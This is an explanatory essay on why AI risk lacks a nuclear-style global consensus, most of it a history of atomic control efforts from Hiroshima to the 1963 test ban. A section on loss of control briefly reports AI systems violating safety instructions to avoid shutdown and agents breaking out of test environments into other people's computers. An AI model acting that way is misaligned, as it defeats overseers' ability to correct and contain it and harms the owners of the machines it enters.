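# Why there is no global consensus on AI risk like the one after Hiroshima, and what could build one

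## What a consensus like the one after Hiroshima would mean

People who want international rules for AI often compare it with nuclear weapons. The United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and on Nagasaki three days later, and no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since. Governments later set up an inspectorate, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and signed treaties to limit nuclear weapons and their spread. In May 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the US Senate that the IAEA was a precedent for regulating technology, as the historian Elisabeth Röhrlich recounts in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*.

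Yvette Cooper, then Britain's foreign secretary, made the comparison with Hiroshima in *Britain’s place in the new world order*, a July 2026 essay for the magazine of Chatham House, a London think tank on international affairs. *UK Foreign Secretary Warns World Cannot Wait for 'AI Hiroshima'*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, has the fullest quotations of what she wrote about AI. In Cooper's account, Hiroshima first showed everyone what the bomb could do, then people began to worry about who else might get it, and "only after" that did countries come to an agreement. She argued that the world should not wait for "an AI equivalent of Hiroshima" before reaching an agreement on AI.

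"Only after" may mean simply that the agreement came later than the bombing, or that the bombing brought it about by convincing people who would not otherwise have been convinced. The first is true but not very informative, since the bomb was a wartime secret until the United States used it. Cooper's comparison is useful only in the second sense, and historians have challenged both halves of it. Röhrlich thinks it "too simple" to say that the shock of the bombings persuaded world leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Early efforts at control failed, several of the people involved believed that nobody could prevent the spread, and the IAEA did not exist until 1957. In *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?*, Garton Ash (2026) fears that even a disaster on that scale would not bring people together over AI, because companies compete for profit and the United States and China compete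 for power.

Cooper's plea not to wait has support beyond the history. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), written by forty specialists from around the world, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence before they make large decisions about AI, but by the time they have it, it may be too late to decide. A catastrophe would provide very good evidence, but it is also what those decisions are meant to prevent.

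### The dangers that "AI risk" covers

Today's leading AI systems are programs that learn from enormous collections of text, images and computer code. Specialists call them general-purpose because the same system can draft a letter, correct a program and answer questions about chemistry, unlike software that does one job, such as reading eye scans. *Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. These systems are improving quickly. According to the United Nations panel, the best systems correctly answered 36% of the questions on GPQA Diamond, a test of doctoral-level science, in 2023 and around 95% by the first half of 2026. Few organisations can build such systems. By the panel's figures, US institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions produced 35, and the rest of the world produced 13.

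An *AI agent* is an AI system that carries out tasks over many steps with little human direction. If you ask an ordinary chatbot why a program keeps crashing, it replies with suggestions. An agent can open the files, run the program, change a line and repeat until the crash is gone, without needing anyone to approve the steps in between. Dickinson (2026), in *AI explained*, describes a shift over the last few years from systems that answered questions to systems that increasingly act with little supervision. One study cited by the UN panel measured the length of software tasks by how long they take a human, and found that the length leading systems can complete had been doubling every four to seven months.

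*Misuse* is harm done by people who deliberately use AI for it. Criminals already do this. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for a regular assessment by independent experts, describes underground marketplaces that sell ready-made AI tools to attackers who lack the skill to write their own. Misuse is hard to separate from legitimate use. In 2026 an AI model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Finding such a flaw helps a computer's owner repair it, but it can also help an attacker break in.

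*Loss of control* means that people no longer have a dependable way to steer, limit or shut down an AI system that acts on its own. Nobody has to intend harm for this to happen. Humans could lose control passively, as a House of Lords Library briefing quoted by the campaign group PauseAI explains, if they stopped overseeing AI systems properly because the systems' decisions had become too opaque, complex or fast to follow. They could also lose control because a system acts against its instructions. The United Nations panel notes that AI systems in laboratory tests have violated safety instructions in ways that avoided a shutdown, and that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking. Garton Ash writes that in 2026, agents from three American companies broke out of their test environments and into other people's computers.

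Either danger could in principle become a *catastrophic risk*, meaning a chance of harm ranging from mass death up to human extinction. Most misuse is far less serious. A forged voice on the telephone and an engineered plague both count as misuse, but someone who worries about forged calls doesn't necessarily agree with someone who worries about engineered plagues.

The International AI Safety Report covers a wider range of risks, which IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* summarises. Besides malicious use, it lists malfunctions, including possible loss of control, and systemic risks, such as damage to the labour market and to human autonomy. More than 100 experts guided the 2026 edition, and according to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, some of the risks they examined have already caused visible harm, while others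 remain uncertain but could be severe. In early 2025, an earlier report in the series found that expert opinion on loss of control varied "greatly", a passage that e-mc2.gr's *What International AI Safety report says on jobs, climate, cyberwar and more* reproduces. Some experts thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and others gave it a modest probability but thought it deserved attention because the harm would be so great.

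So many people can agree that AI is dangerous without agreeing on any particular danger. Cooper mostly fears misuse by hostile states' proxies, criminal groups and terrorists. Five months after her essay, Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) urged Britain to seek global guardrails (limits on what developers may build and what their systems may do) against loss of control. A government could commit to keeping AI away from terrorists and still consider loss of control unrealistic.

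### Who agrees, and on what

A consensus is broad agreement within a group, and the groups that matter here are experts, publics and governments. *Expert consensus*, *public consensus* and *government consensus* can come at different times, and one need not lead to another. For example, a government may ignore its scientists or sign a treaty its citizens have never heard of.

Unanimity is too much to ask. The UN panel's members affirmed a "broad consensus" on their report without each endorsing every point in it, and that is a sensible standard for experts. For publics, a clear majority in most of the countries polled is about the best that anyone can measure, and setting an exact percentage would be falsely precise. With governments, which ones agree matters more than how many. In 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters and China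 had 15%. If 190 states agreed about frontier AI and those two did not, the danger would be roughly the same as before. Cooper wants both countries involved. She also advises Britain to expect less of Washington, as The Next Web's *UK’s Cooper warns of an AI ‘Hiroshima’ and calls for global rules* points out, and that makes her task harder.

People in any of these groups can agree on three things: that a danger is real, that others see it too, and what to do about it. The table lists what would count as evidence of each kind of agreement.

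| | The danger is real | Others see it too | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Large majorities in surveys, or a joint assessment by specialists from rival countries | Specialists judge their colleagues' views correctly | Specialists back the same measure by name |
| Publics | Majorities in many countries, the US and China included, fear the same named danger | People think that most others share their fear | Majorities back the same measure even when they hear its cost |
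| Governments | Official statements name the danger, from Washington and Beijing as well | Rivals acknowledge in public that both sides see it | States accept commitments that limit what they would otherwise do |

Among experts, the UN panel is the clearest example of agreement that the danger is real. Its members, who include two Americans, two Chinese and a Russian, agreed on a text warning that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks may lead to catastrophe. However, they served in a personal capacity, and their text commits no government to anything. As for the public, Cooper told the *Guardian* that people across the world "are feeling the same thing" about AI, that it has great potential and carries huge risk. This is a politician's impression, which polls can check. Among heads of state, Xi Jinping has insisted that AI must always remain under human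 control, as Garton Ash reports. His speech shows what his government is willing to say, but it doesn't establish a consensus among leaders.

Knowing that others also see the danger can matter a good deal. Suppose that two governments each privately believe a frontier system could escape human control, but each thinks the other is unworried. Each expects its rival to press ahead, so each presses ahead too, despite their shared belief. They lack *common knowledge*, which exists when everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Public statements can help create it. When UN Secretary-General António Guterres launched the panel's report in July 2026, he declared, "We can no longer say we did not know" (UN News, 2026). A minister who already knew everything in the report would still learn that other ministers had now heard it as well. The joint text also helped create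 common knowledge among the panel's own experts, since each member could see that the rest had accepted it.

Members of the public are in a worse position, because most can only guess what strangers think. People can also use AI to distort those guesses. The UN panel uses the term "synthetic consensus" for AI-generated material produced in bulk to fake public agreement. A campaign using it could make a fringe opinion look like everyone's, and presumably could also make people suspicious of a real majority.

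The word "consensus" is most likely to mislead when it refers to agreement on what to do, because people use it for such different things. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) records what a group of experts thinks researchers should work on, such as better ways to assess the risk of losing control. Someone could accept every item and still oppose every proposed law. The United Nations General Assembly created the scientific panel in a resolution of 26 August 2025, which it adopted "by consensus", meaning in UN practice that no state insisted on a vote. The states agreed to commission annual reports, which are worth having but do not restrain anyone who is building AI. PauseAI claims to speak for a growing number of concerned citizens who want the British government to act. That may well be true, but it doesn't establish what most citizens would support.

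People who agree about a danger can still disagree about the remedy. Like Cooper, Des Browne (2026), a former British defence secretary, compares AI with nuclear war and thinks governments have a common interest in acting. But Browne wants a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, while Cooper, also a British politician, wants guardrails that would let countries enjoy the benefits of AI. A prohibition and a set of guardrails would need quite different treaties.

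Cooper thinks a public consensus on the danger more or less exists already. She thinks the world lacks "sufficient international consensus on how to approach safety and guardrails", which is an agreement among governments on what to do. She could be right about both claims or only one.

### What the comparison takes for granted

We can't safely assume that there was a consensus on nuclear risk after Hiroshima or that there is none on AI risk now, but anyone who asks why AI has no similar consensus is assuming both.

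What there is to explain about AI depends on whether the bombings themselves produced a consensus in 1945 and, if so, in which group, on what, and how soon. Several years of warnings about AI with no comparable result look like a failure if governments agreed on nuclear controls within months because of what they had seen, but fairly ordinary if agreement took decades. Expressions of alarm about the bombings are easy to find. Chatham House's magazine, for example, has republished part of its own response as *The atomic bombing of Japan* (Wimperis, 2025), under the headline "Nothing can ever be the same again". But H. E. Wimperis belonged to the institute's study group on atomic energy, so this is one British specialist's reaction, not evidence of what the American public wanted or what the Soviet government was prepared to sign.

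Whether AI still lacks a consensus in December 2026 also has to be judged separately for each group and each danger. That month, Chatham House still described global guardrails against loss of control as something for Britain to secure, with American and Chinese support yet to be won. This is evidence about whether governments agree on remedies. Experts, publics or even the same governments might already agree that the danger is real, even without a treaty.

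## The nuclear record, 1945 to 1949: shared alarm and failed agreement

If Hiroshima created a consensus, polls from the following months should show it. Between 10 and 15 August 1945, just after the bombing of Nagasaki, Gallup asked Americans whether they approved of using the new atomic bomb on Japanese cities, and 85% approved while 10% disapproved (Gallup, 2005). *The Quarter's Polls* (Jackson, 1946) includes a *Fortune* survey released that autumn, in which 22.7% of Americans thought the United States should have dropped many more atomic bombs before Japan had a chance to surrender, and only 4.5% thought it should have dropped none.

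The same public feared the next war. In a National Opinion Research Center survey released in December, 83% saw a real danger that atomic bombs would kill most of the world's city dwellers in another world war, and 59% saw a real danger of an atomic attack on the United States within 25 years. People could hold both opinions because many thought the bomb would keep the peace. Forty-seven percent said its discovery made another world war less likely, while 18% said it made one more likely. The British gave similar answers.

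However, few people considered the bomb the country's most important problem. When Gallup asked in October what that problem would be over the next year, 42% said jobs, 32% said strikes and labour troubles, and 2% said controlling the atomic bomb. The one-year horizon probably lowered the last figure, since people could dread atomic war without expecting it within a year, but 2% is still strikingly low for a poll taken less than three months after Hiroshima.

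Americans' views on what to do about the bomb depended on how pollsters phrased the question. When asked whether the new United Nations Security Council should control the secret of making atomic bombs, 17% said yes and 71% wanted the United States to keep it. But in another survey, 48% said the country should rely for its defence on the world organisation's ability to prevent any use of the bomb, while 43% preferred to rely on making better bombs than anyone else. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) cites a third poll in which 67% wanted the great powers and other countries to agree never to use atomic bombs. A clear majority therefore supported a promise not to use the bomb but opposed sharing the secret, which any serious system of control would require.

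### What people saw, and what they didn't

In 1945 few people outside Japan knew what the bombs had done to human bodies. The American occupation authorities imposed a press code on Japan that September, and their censors held back accounts and photographs of the victims. Wilfred Burchett, an Australian reporter, got a story about radiation sickness in Hiroshima into London's *Daily Express*, but censors stopped the dispatches that George Weller of the *Chicago Daily News* wrote from Nagasaki. The Americans also confiscated a Japanese crew's film of the two cities and kept it from the public for about two decades. Some officials thought it was useful to keep the public ignorant. A later report for the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, quoted by Zaidi and Dafoe, warned against impressing on democratic peoples "the horrors of future wars of mass destruction" while the populations of police states knew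 nothing of them.

John Hersey's article "Hiroshima" did more than anything else to fill the gap. *The New Yorker* devoted its entire issue of 31 August 1946 to the article, which followed six survivors through the explosion and its aftermath in flat, exact prose, without arguing for any policy. The issue sold out, actors read the text on national radio, and the book version became a bestseller. Criticism of the bombing worried officials enough that Henry Stimson, the wartime secretary of war, published a long defence of the decision in *Harper's* in February 1947.

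It is much harder to find an effect on policy. Hersey's detailed account of the victims appeared more than two months after the United States had presented its plan for international control. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the administration had already lost whatever hope it had in such control by the middle of 1946, before Americans could read the article.

Paul Boyer's *By the Bomb's Early Light* (1985), the best-known history of American reactions, describes intense fear in the first months after Hiroshima, mixed with hopes of cheap electricity and new medicines. In Boyer's account, most Americans had accepted the bomb as part of their country's defences by the end of the decade. The fear began to fade early, and not only in America. In June 1946 The Spectator (1946), a British weekly, was already looking back on "the first shock of horror of ten months ago" and calling for an effort to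 keep the subject before the public.

The evidence for Japan and the Soviet Union is much poorer. Occupation censorship limited what Japanese survivors could publish, and a mass movement against the bomb arose in Japan only in 1954. Stalin's Soviet Union had no independent pollsters, and its newspapers gave Hiroshima very little space. Alexander Werth, a British correspondent in Moscow, later recalled that the news depressed everyone because people took the bomb as a threat to Russia. The historian David Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that he had little to work from before Soviet sources opened in the late 1980s except official statements, opaque military writing and what the US government released.

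The Soviet government's reaction is better documented. In August 1945 Stalin launched a crash programme to build a bomb, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, an essay based on documents from his personal files. He was certainly alarmed, but because the Americans had the bomb and he did not.

### The scientists' campaign

Some physicists saw the political problem before anyone used the bomb. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Franklin Roosevelt that August, and urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and begin talks on controlling atomic energy. Bohr left the meeting with Roosevelt believing he had made an impression, but Zaidi and Dafoe think the impression was mainly that he might be a security risk. Churchill considered him "very near the edge of mortal crimes".

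In June 1945 a committee of seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, chaired by James Franck, sent the War Department what became known as the Franck Report. They argued that the United States could not keep its lead for more than a few years, and that if it used the bomb on Japan without warning, other countries would not trust it when it later proposed international control. They wanted the United States to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place first. A panel of four senior physicists, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory where scientists designed the bomb, disagreed and advised that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war.

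After August the scientists could make their case in public. That autumn, groups from the project's sites formed the Federation of Atomic Scientists, which soon became the Federation of American Scientists, and the Chicago group founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. They argued that other countries would soon have the bomb, because the basic physics was known everywhere. Since there was no defence against it, they said, only international control could make anyone safe. Between October and December 1945 about thirty of them went to Washington, where they lobbied, gave interviews and spoke on the radio. The historian Jessica Wang, whom Zaidi and Dafoe quote, thinks they had more influence than their numbers warranted.

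Their clearest victory was on a domestic question. Most of the younger scientists opposed a bill that would have given the army a large role in running American atomic energy, and in August 1946 Congress created a civilian commission instead. The historian Barton Bernstein found that in 1946 American scientists put far more energy and thought into the fight over the bill than into examining their country's plans for international control.

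The scientists did much less well against the popular belief in an "atomic secret", a sort of recipe that the United States could lock away or a spy could steal. They kept explaining that the difficult part of making a bomb was the industry and expertise it required. But General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, kept talking about the secret, and the public expected him to know. When reports of Soviet atomic spies broke in February 1946, support for international control dropped among both the public and officials. George Kennan, an American diplomat and specialist on the Soviet Union, met members of the scientists' movement that summer and reported that politically they were "as innocent as six-year-old maidens".

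A more serious criticism, from Boyer, was that the scientists relied on fear, which did not necessarily lead the public to support their goals. A frightened citizen might want an international authority or a bigger American arsenal. Zaidi and Dafoe mention a 1947 poll in which a majority of Americans thought atomic bombs made war less likely and were also willing to start an atomic war.

### A plan for international ownership

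Less than six months after Hiroshima, governments had publicly agreed on the goal of eliminating atomic weapons, but not on how to reach it. On 15 November 1945 President Harry Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada declared that atomic weapons were a means of destruction "hitherto unknown", that there could be no adequate defence against them, and that no nation could keep a monopoly. In December Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on the subject. On 24 January 1946 the General Assembly created the UN Atomic Energy Commission in its first resolution, which no country voted against, and asked for proposals to eliminate atomic weapons from national arsenals.

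The US State Department gave the problem to a committee under Dean Acheson, its second-ranking official, which passed it to five consultants. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power agency, chaired the group. The others were three senior businessmen and Oppenheimer, who explained the physics to the rest and did most of the drafting. In March 1946 they produced *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. It describes how they reached a conclusion that none of them had started with.

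The consultants first considered an agreement in which countries would promise not to build bombs and inspectors would check that they kept the promise. But making fuel for a power station and making explosive for a bomb share many of the same steps. Enriching uranium would therefore be legal, and an inspector who found a country doing it would have to work out what the country meant to do next. The consultants estimated that a single plant of one type would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as meters, and keep track of where scientists and probably even students were working. Able people would not want such a job, and inspectors could not look for a technique they had never heard of. Worst of all, each country would suspect its neighbours of cheating, which would give it a reason to cheat too.

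So they proposed to take the dangerous work away from countries. An international Atomic Development Authority would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant capable of making bomb material. Countries could still do research and operate safe reactors under licence. Inspectors wouldn't have to judge anyone's intentions, because any national enrichment plant would itself be a violation. The consultants thought the scheme manageable because uranium is the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction, so the Authority would mainly have to control one material. It would spread its plants among countries so that no one would be left with all of them if the system collapsed. If a government seized the plants on its territory, the others would have clear warning.

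The scheme had two weak points. First, the consultants hoped to "denature" reactor fuel by mixing in another form of the same element, so that the fuel would be very hard to use in a bomb. Other scientists soon objected that this would not work reliably. Second, the United States would hand over its knowledge and plants in stages and could go on making bombs until a later date, which the consultants left to negotiation. They reassured American readers that if the plan broke down along the way, "we shall be in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons". Soviet officials could read this too, because the government sold the text to the public for twenty cents.

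### Baruch, Gromyko and the vote

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American proposal, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report. On 14 June 1946 he told the UN Atomic Energy Commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead", meaning the living and the dead. In the same speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he warned that "terror is not enough to inhibit the use of the atomic bomb".

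Baruch kept the international authority but demanded swift and certain penalties for violations, and insisted that no country be able to use its veto to escape them. The consultants had deliberately said nothing about punishment, according to the US Department of Energy's history, to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China could each veto a decision of the Security Council, and the Soviet Union, which was usually outvoted, valued that power highly.

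Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed a treaty that put disarmament first, at a time when only the United States had atomic weapons. *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a newspaper report from that month, gives its main terms: countries would ban the production and use of atomic weapons, destroy existing stocks within three months, and pass laws within six months to punish violations.

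| | Acheson-Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium mines | The international authority owns them | Private firms may run them under supervision | Countries keep them |
| First step | The authority takes control of raw materials | A survey of raw materials, Soviet ones included | A ban on atomic weapons |
| American bombs | Given up at a later stage, to be negotiated | Given up gradually, once controls are in place | Destroyed within three months |
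| Violations | No penalties named | Swift punishment, with no veto | Punishment under national law; Security Council action subject to veto |

At the end of July, Gromyko told a committee of the Commission that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection and that only cooperation among nations could guarantee control, the New Zealand Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control* reported. Moscow's public position then softened. In October, according to the Wilson Center essay, Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a physicist advising the Soviet delegation, warned that his side looked as if it opposed verification altogether. In November, Stalin approved a proposal from his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. This control would operate within the Security Council system, where the veto applied.

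At the end of December 1946 the Commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. Shils, in *The Failure of the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission*, written as the Commission's work ended in 1948, records that the Soviet Union rejected a second majority report in September 1947 and that the majority then rejected the latest Soviet proposals. On 29 August 1949 Soviet scientists tested their own atomic bomb.

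### Why the negotiations failed

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning there were so many obstacles that removing one or two would not have produced an agreement. They doubt that clearer thinking or better-informed officials would have changed the result.

The order of the steps was probably the hardest issue to negotiate. Washington wanted controls first and disarmament afterwards, and Moscow wanted the reverse. Whoever went first would be exposed if the other side then backed out. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, pointed out that the Soviet Union's only bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. The Baruch Plan would have required it to give up both at the start, while the Americans kept their bombs. Critics have blamed Baruch for this, but the consultants had also made control of raw materials the Authority's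 first job.

Sovereignty and distrust made the problem worse. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have opened the Soviet Union to foreigners to a degree that Stalin considered dangerous in itself, and international ownership of mines and factories would have been even more intrusive. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2005) attributes the failure mainly to Stalin's refusal to accept limits on Soviet sovereignty when he was close to having his own bomb. Meanwhile, disputes over Poland, Germany and Iran were weakening what remained of the wartime alliance.

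Secrecy mainly hurt the American side. Groves usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. He based this partly on a secret effort to buy up the world's uranium, which few people knew enough about to question. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran American wartime science, had estimated in 1944 that other countries could catch up in four years. In *Fortune*'s 1945 survey, as Jackson records, 65.6% of Americans expected another country to have the bomb within about five years, which was a more accurate forecast than Groves's. The error mattered because officials who expected a long monopoly had little reason to make painful concessions to avoid an arms race.

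Domestic politics explains why Truman picked Baruch and why Baruch made so much of the veto. The veto itself hardly mattered, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond as they liked, up to war, whatever the Security Council decided. Baruch made compromise harder by turning the veto into a matter of principle in front of the American public. But it seems unlikely that Stalin would have accepted the rest of the plan even if Baruch had dropped this point.

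Historians disagree about whether the Americans ever made a serious offer. Zaidi and Dafoe think that the Acheson-Lilienthal Report was written in good faith but that Baruch was at best weakly committed to an agreement. Shane Maddock, in *Nuclear Apartheid* (2010), takes the harsher view that Baruch designed his plan as a propaganda ploy. If Maddock is right, the vote of December 1946 shows only that Stalin rejected a bad offer, and nobody can be sure how he would have responded to a good one. The historian Vladislav Zubok has speculated that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating.

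The balance of evidence still favours Zaidi and Dafoe. Stalin started his crash programme before the Americans had a plan for him to reject. His files show that he and Molotov worked hard on how their position looked, but that doesn't show that they wanted a deal. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up building a bomb. But he added that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons", which supports Maddock a little.

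### What people agreed on by 1949

Governments still agreed on the goal after they had failed to agree on the means. On 14 December 1946, about two weeks before the Commission's vote, a committee of all the General Assembly's members unanimously adopted a resolution on reducing armaments, which included a call for faster work on keeping atomic weapons out of national forces. The resolution contained most of the changes Molotov had wanted. Governments had thus said repeatedly, in front of one another, that atomic weapons were a grave danger, but they may have lacked common knowledge of each other's willingness to give something up.

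Even about the danger, governments agreed less than they seemed to. Historians cited by Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that Stalin did not appear to fear the bomb's destructive effects or an arms race, and thought he could catch up. He objected to an American monopoly, while American officials increasingly worried about a Soviet bomb. A government that fears only its rival's bombs can sign the same resolution as one that fears all nuclear weapons, but its natural response is to build more of its own.

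People in the United States, Britain and Canada knew that the bomb was terrible. American polls show widespread fear of another war, but no settled demand for international control. In Canada, 58% wanted to keep the details of the bomb secret, and 32% would have given them to a world government. Little is known about what Soviet and Japanese citizens wanted, so nobody can show that there was a worldwide public consensus in these years.

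The scientists came closest to a consensus. Most of those who spoke out agreed that the danger was real and the American monopoly temporary, and they were right about the timing. Their agreement on a remedy did not last. By the middle of 1947 Oppenheimer, who had drafted most of the plan for international ownership, was asking the new American delegate to withdraw from the talks because he had decided that negotiating with the Soviet Union was impossible. Edward Teller, another physicist from the bomb project, believed that the United States could build a far more powerful hydrogen bomb. The American stockpile grew from fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 to more than 100 in 1949, and after the Soviet test that year the United States went ahead with the hydrogen bomb too.

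## The nuclear record, 1954 to 1987: how agreement was built

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, which it governed on behalf of the United Nations. The planners of the test, code-named Castle Bravo, expected an explosion equal to 6 million tons of TNT, but it reached 15 million, about a thousand times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) explains that the explosion threw up enormous amounts of radioactive debris because the device stood on a coral reef. The Americans evacuated 236 islanders. Nobody warned the 23 men on the *Lucky Dragon*, a Japanese fishing boat 14 miles outside the zone the US Navy had closed to shipping, and radioactive ash fell on them too.

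Washington had meant to keep even the word "hydrogen" out of public discussion, but it lost control of the story on 14 March, when the boat reached port with a sick crew and a hold full of tuna. During the occupation of Japan, American censors had kept the victims of Hiroshima out of public view. But the occupation had ended in 1952 and Japan had no atomic secrecy laws, so Japanese scientists could publish what they found in the ash. The boat's radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September of a liver illness that the radiation may have made worse.

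Bravo frightened people in a different way from Hiroshima, because they didn't have to imagine a war to worry about it. The historian Toshihiro Higuchi told the magazine *Distillations* that people realised they could be exposed to the contamination "through our food, our water, and our air". Anyone with a Geiger counter could check a fish for it. Later in the decade, scientists in St Louis began collecting children's milk teeth and found that strontium-90, a radioactive product of the tests, was building up in them.

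In Japan the reaction came close to a public consensus. The *Asia-Pacific Journal* cites a poll in which 2% of Japanese approved of nuclear testing unconditionally. Five hundred fishmongers, whose customers were afraid of "A-bombed tuna", met at Tokyo's main fish market and started a petition, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Housewives and Fishmongers Defeat the US Nuclear Establishment*. A reading group of housewives in the Suginami district helped launch another. The No More Hiroshima & Nagasaki Museum puts the campaign's eventual total at more than 30 million signatures, or about one for every three people in the country.

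Governments moved much less. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a "standstill" on testing in April 1954, and the Marshall Islanders petitioned the United Nations to stop the tests near their homes. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, rejected a pause because they thought the United States was ahead and the Soviet Union would cheat. President Dwight Eisenhower was tempted by the idea. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) quotes him telling his advisers in May, "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers." But he didn't overrule the officials who wanted to keep testing. Between 1953 and 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 tests in the atmosphere.

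Protest spread all the same. In 1958 the American chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition against testing from more than 9,000 scientists, and large disarmament groups formed in Britain and the United States. The historian Paul Boyer cited a 1959 poll in which 64% of Americans named nuclear war as the country's most urgent problem. In October 1945, 2% had named control of the bomb. The questions differed, but the gap is so wide that the American public seems more likely to have begun taking the danger seriously in the late 1950s than in 1945.

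### The Russell-Einstein Manifesto and Pugwash

Bravo also brought the scientists back into politics. On 9 July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell released a statement that Albert Einstein had signed shortly before his death. Nine other scientists signed it too, including a French communist and a Japanese physicist. The Russell-Einstein Manifesto cited the *Lucky Dragon* as proof that bombs could spread death much further than anyone had supposed. It warned that governments would break any promise not to use hydrogen bombs once a war began, so they had to find ways to avoid war itself. It also called on scientists from both sides of the Cold War to meet.

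In July 1957, 22 scientists met in the Canadian village of Pugwash for the first Pugwash conference. The industrialist Cyrus Eaton paid for the meeting and insisted on holding it there, where he had a country lodge. The conferences became a regular, private forum where scientists who knew their governments' thinking could discuss weapons without representing anyone. At first, Americans and Soviets had almost nowhere else to do this. The Soviet government hoped to use the meetings for propaganda and tried to direct its delegation, and some Western critics have seen the scientists as unwitting Soviet assets.

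The historians Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018), in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, think that Pugwash arguably affected the climate of opinion and may have affected policy directly, but that its influence is hard to assess because of its informality and the secrecy of many records. Its supporters go further, and a British Pugwash (2025) booklet describes the conferences as "widely credited with laying the foundations" for five treaties, including those on nuclear tests, the spread of nuclear weapons and missile defence. The treaties had different origins, so this claim has to be checked against each one.

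### From fallout to the test ban

Serious talks on a test ban began in 1958. That summer, experts from both sides met in Geneva and agreed that 170 monitoring posts could detect even small atmospheric explosions and 90% of underground ones above five kilotons. The three nuclear powers then stopped testing while they negotiated. But underground explosions can look like earthquakes on a seismograph, so the Americans wanted the right to send inspectors to suspicious sites. The Soviets regarded inspectors as spies. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, later admitted that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". In 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union resumed testing, and the United States followed within weeks.

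At a Pugwash meeting in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists tried to resolve the dispute by backing "black boxes", sealed automatic stations that would record earth tremors inside each country. Khrushchev welcomed the idea in a letter to President John F. Kennedy. According to the US Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, Kennedy's science adviser told him that the boxes could not replace inspections because so little was known about Soviet earthquakes, and Kennedy turned the proposal down. The British government gave Parliament much the same answer that December (Hansard, 1962). The treaty of 1963 avoided the problem by leaving underground tests legal. The best-known Pugwash proposal on testing therefore showed that scientists from the two blocs could agree, but it did not become the basis of the treaty.

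In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba and blockaded the island. For nearly two weeks the two countries were close to war. Khrushchev withdrew the missiles in return for a public American promise not to invade Cuba and a secret one to remove American missiles from Turkey. In their last letters of the crisis both leaders mentioned arms control, and Kennedy hoped for progress "as we step back from danger".

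The first result of the Cuban missile crisis was a modest agreement, in June 1963, to set up a direct teletype link between Washington and Moscow, the "hotline". During the crisis, diplomatic messages had taken hours to send, decode and translate, and Khrushchev had his final offer read out on Radio Moscow to save time. The hotline gave both governments a faster way to prevent misunderstandings without requiring them to give up weapons or admit inspectors.

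The test ban is harder to credit to the crisis, because the Americans had already proposed a ban limited to atmospheric tests in 1959 and 1961. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed it again in August 1962, two months before the missiles were discovered. Khrushchev kept refusing until late spring 1963, when he became willing to accept an existing draft. The crisis was one of several reasons. Kennedy and Khrushchev had been communicating privately, including through Norman Cousins, a magazine editor who visited Khrushchev twice on Kennedy's behalf. Pietrobon (2016) considers Cousins's part small but important. In June, Kennedy gave a conciliatory speech that Khrushchev called the best by any president since Roosevelt. Moscow's quarrel with China was also worsening, and a treaty would make China look like the country that refused to cooperate.

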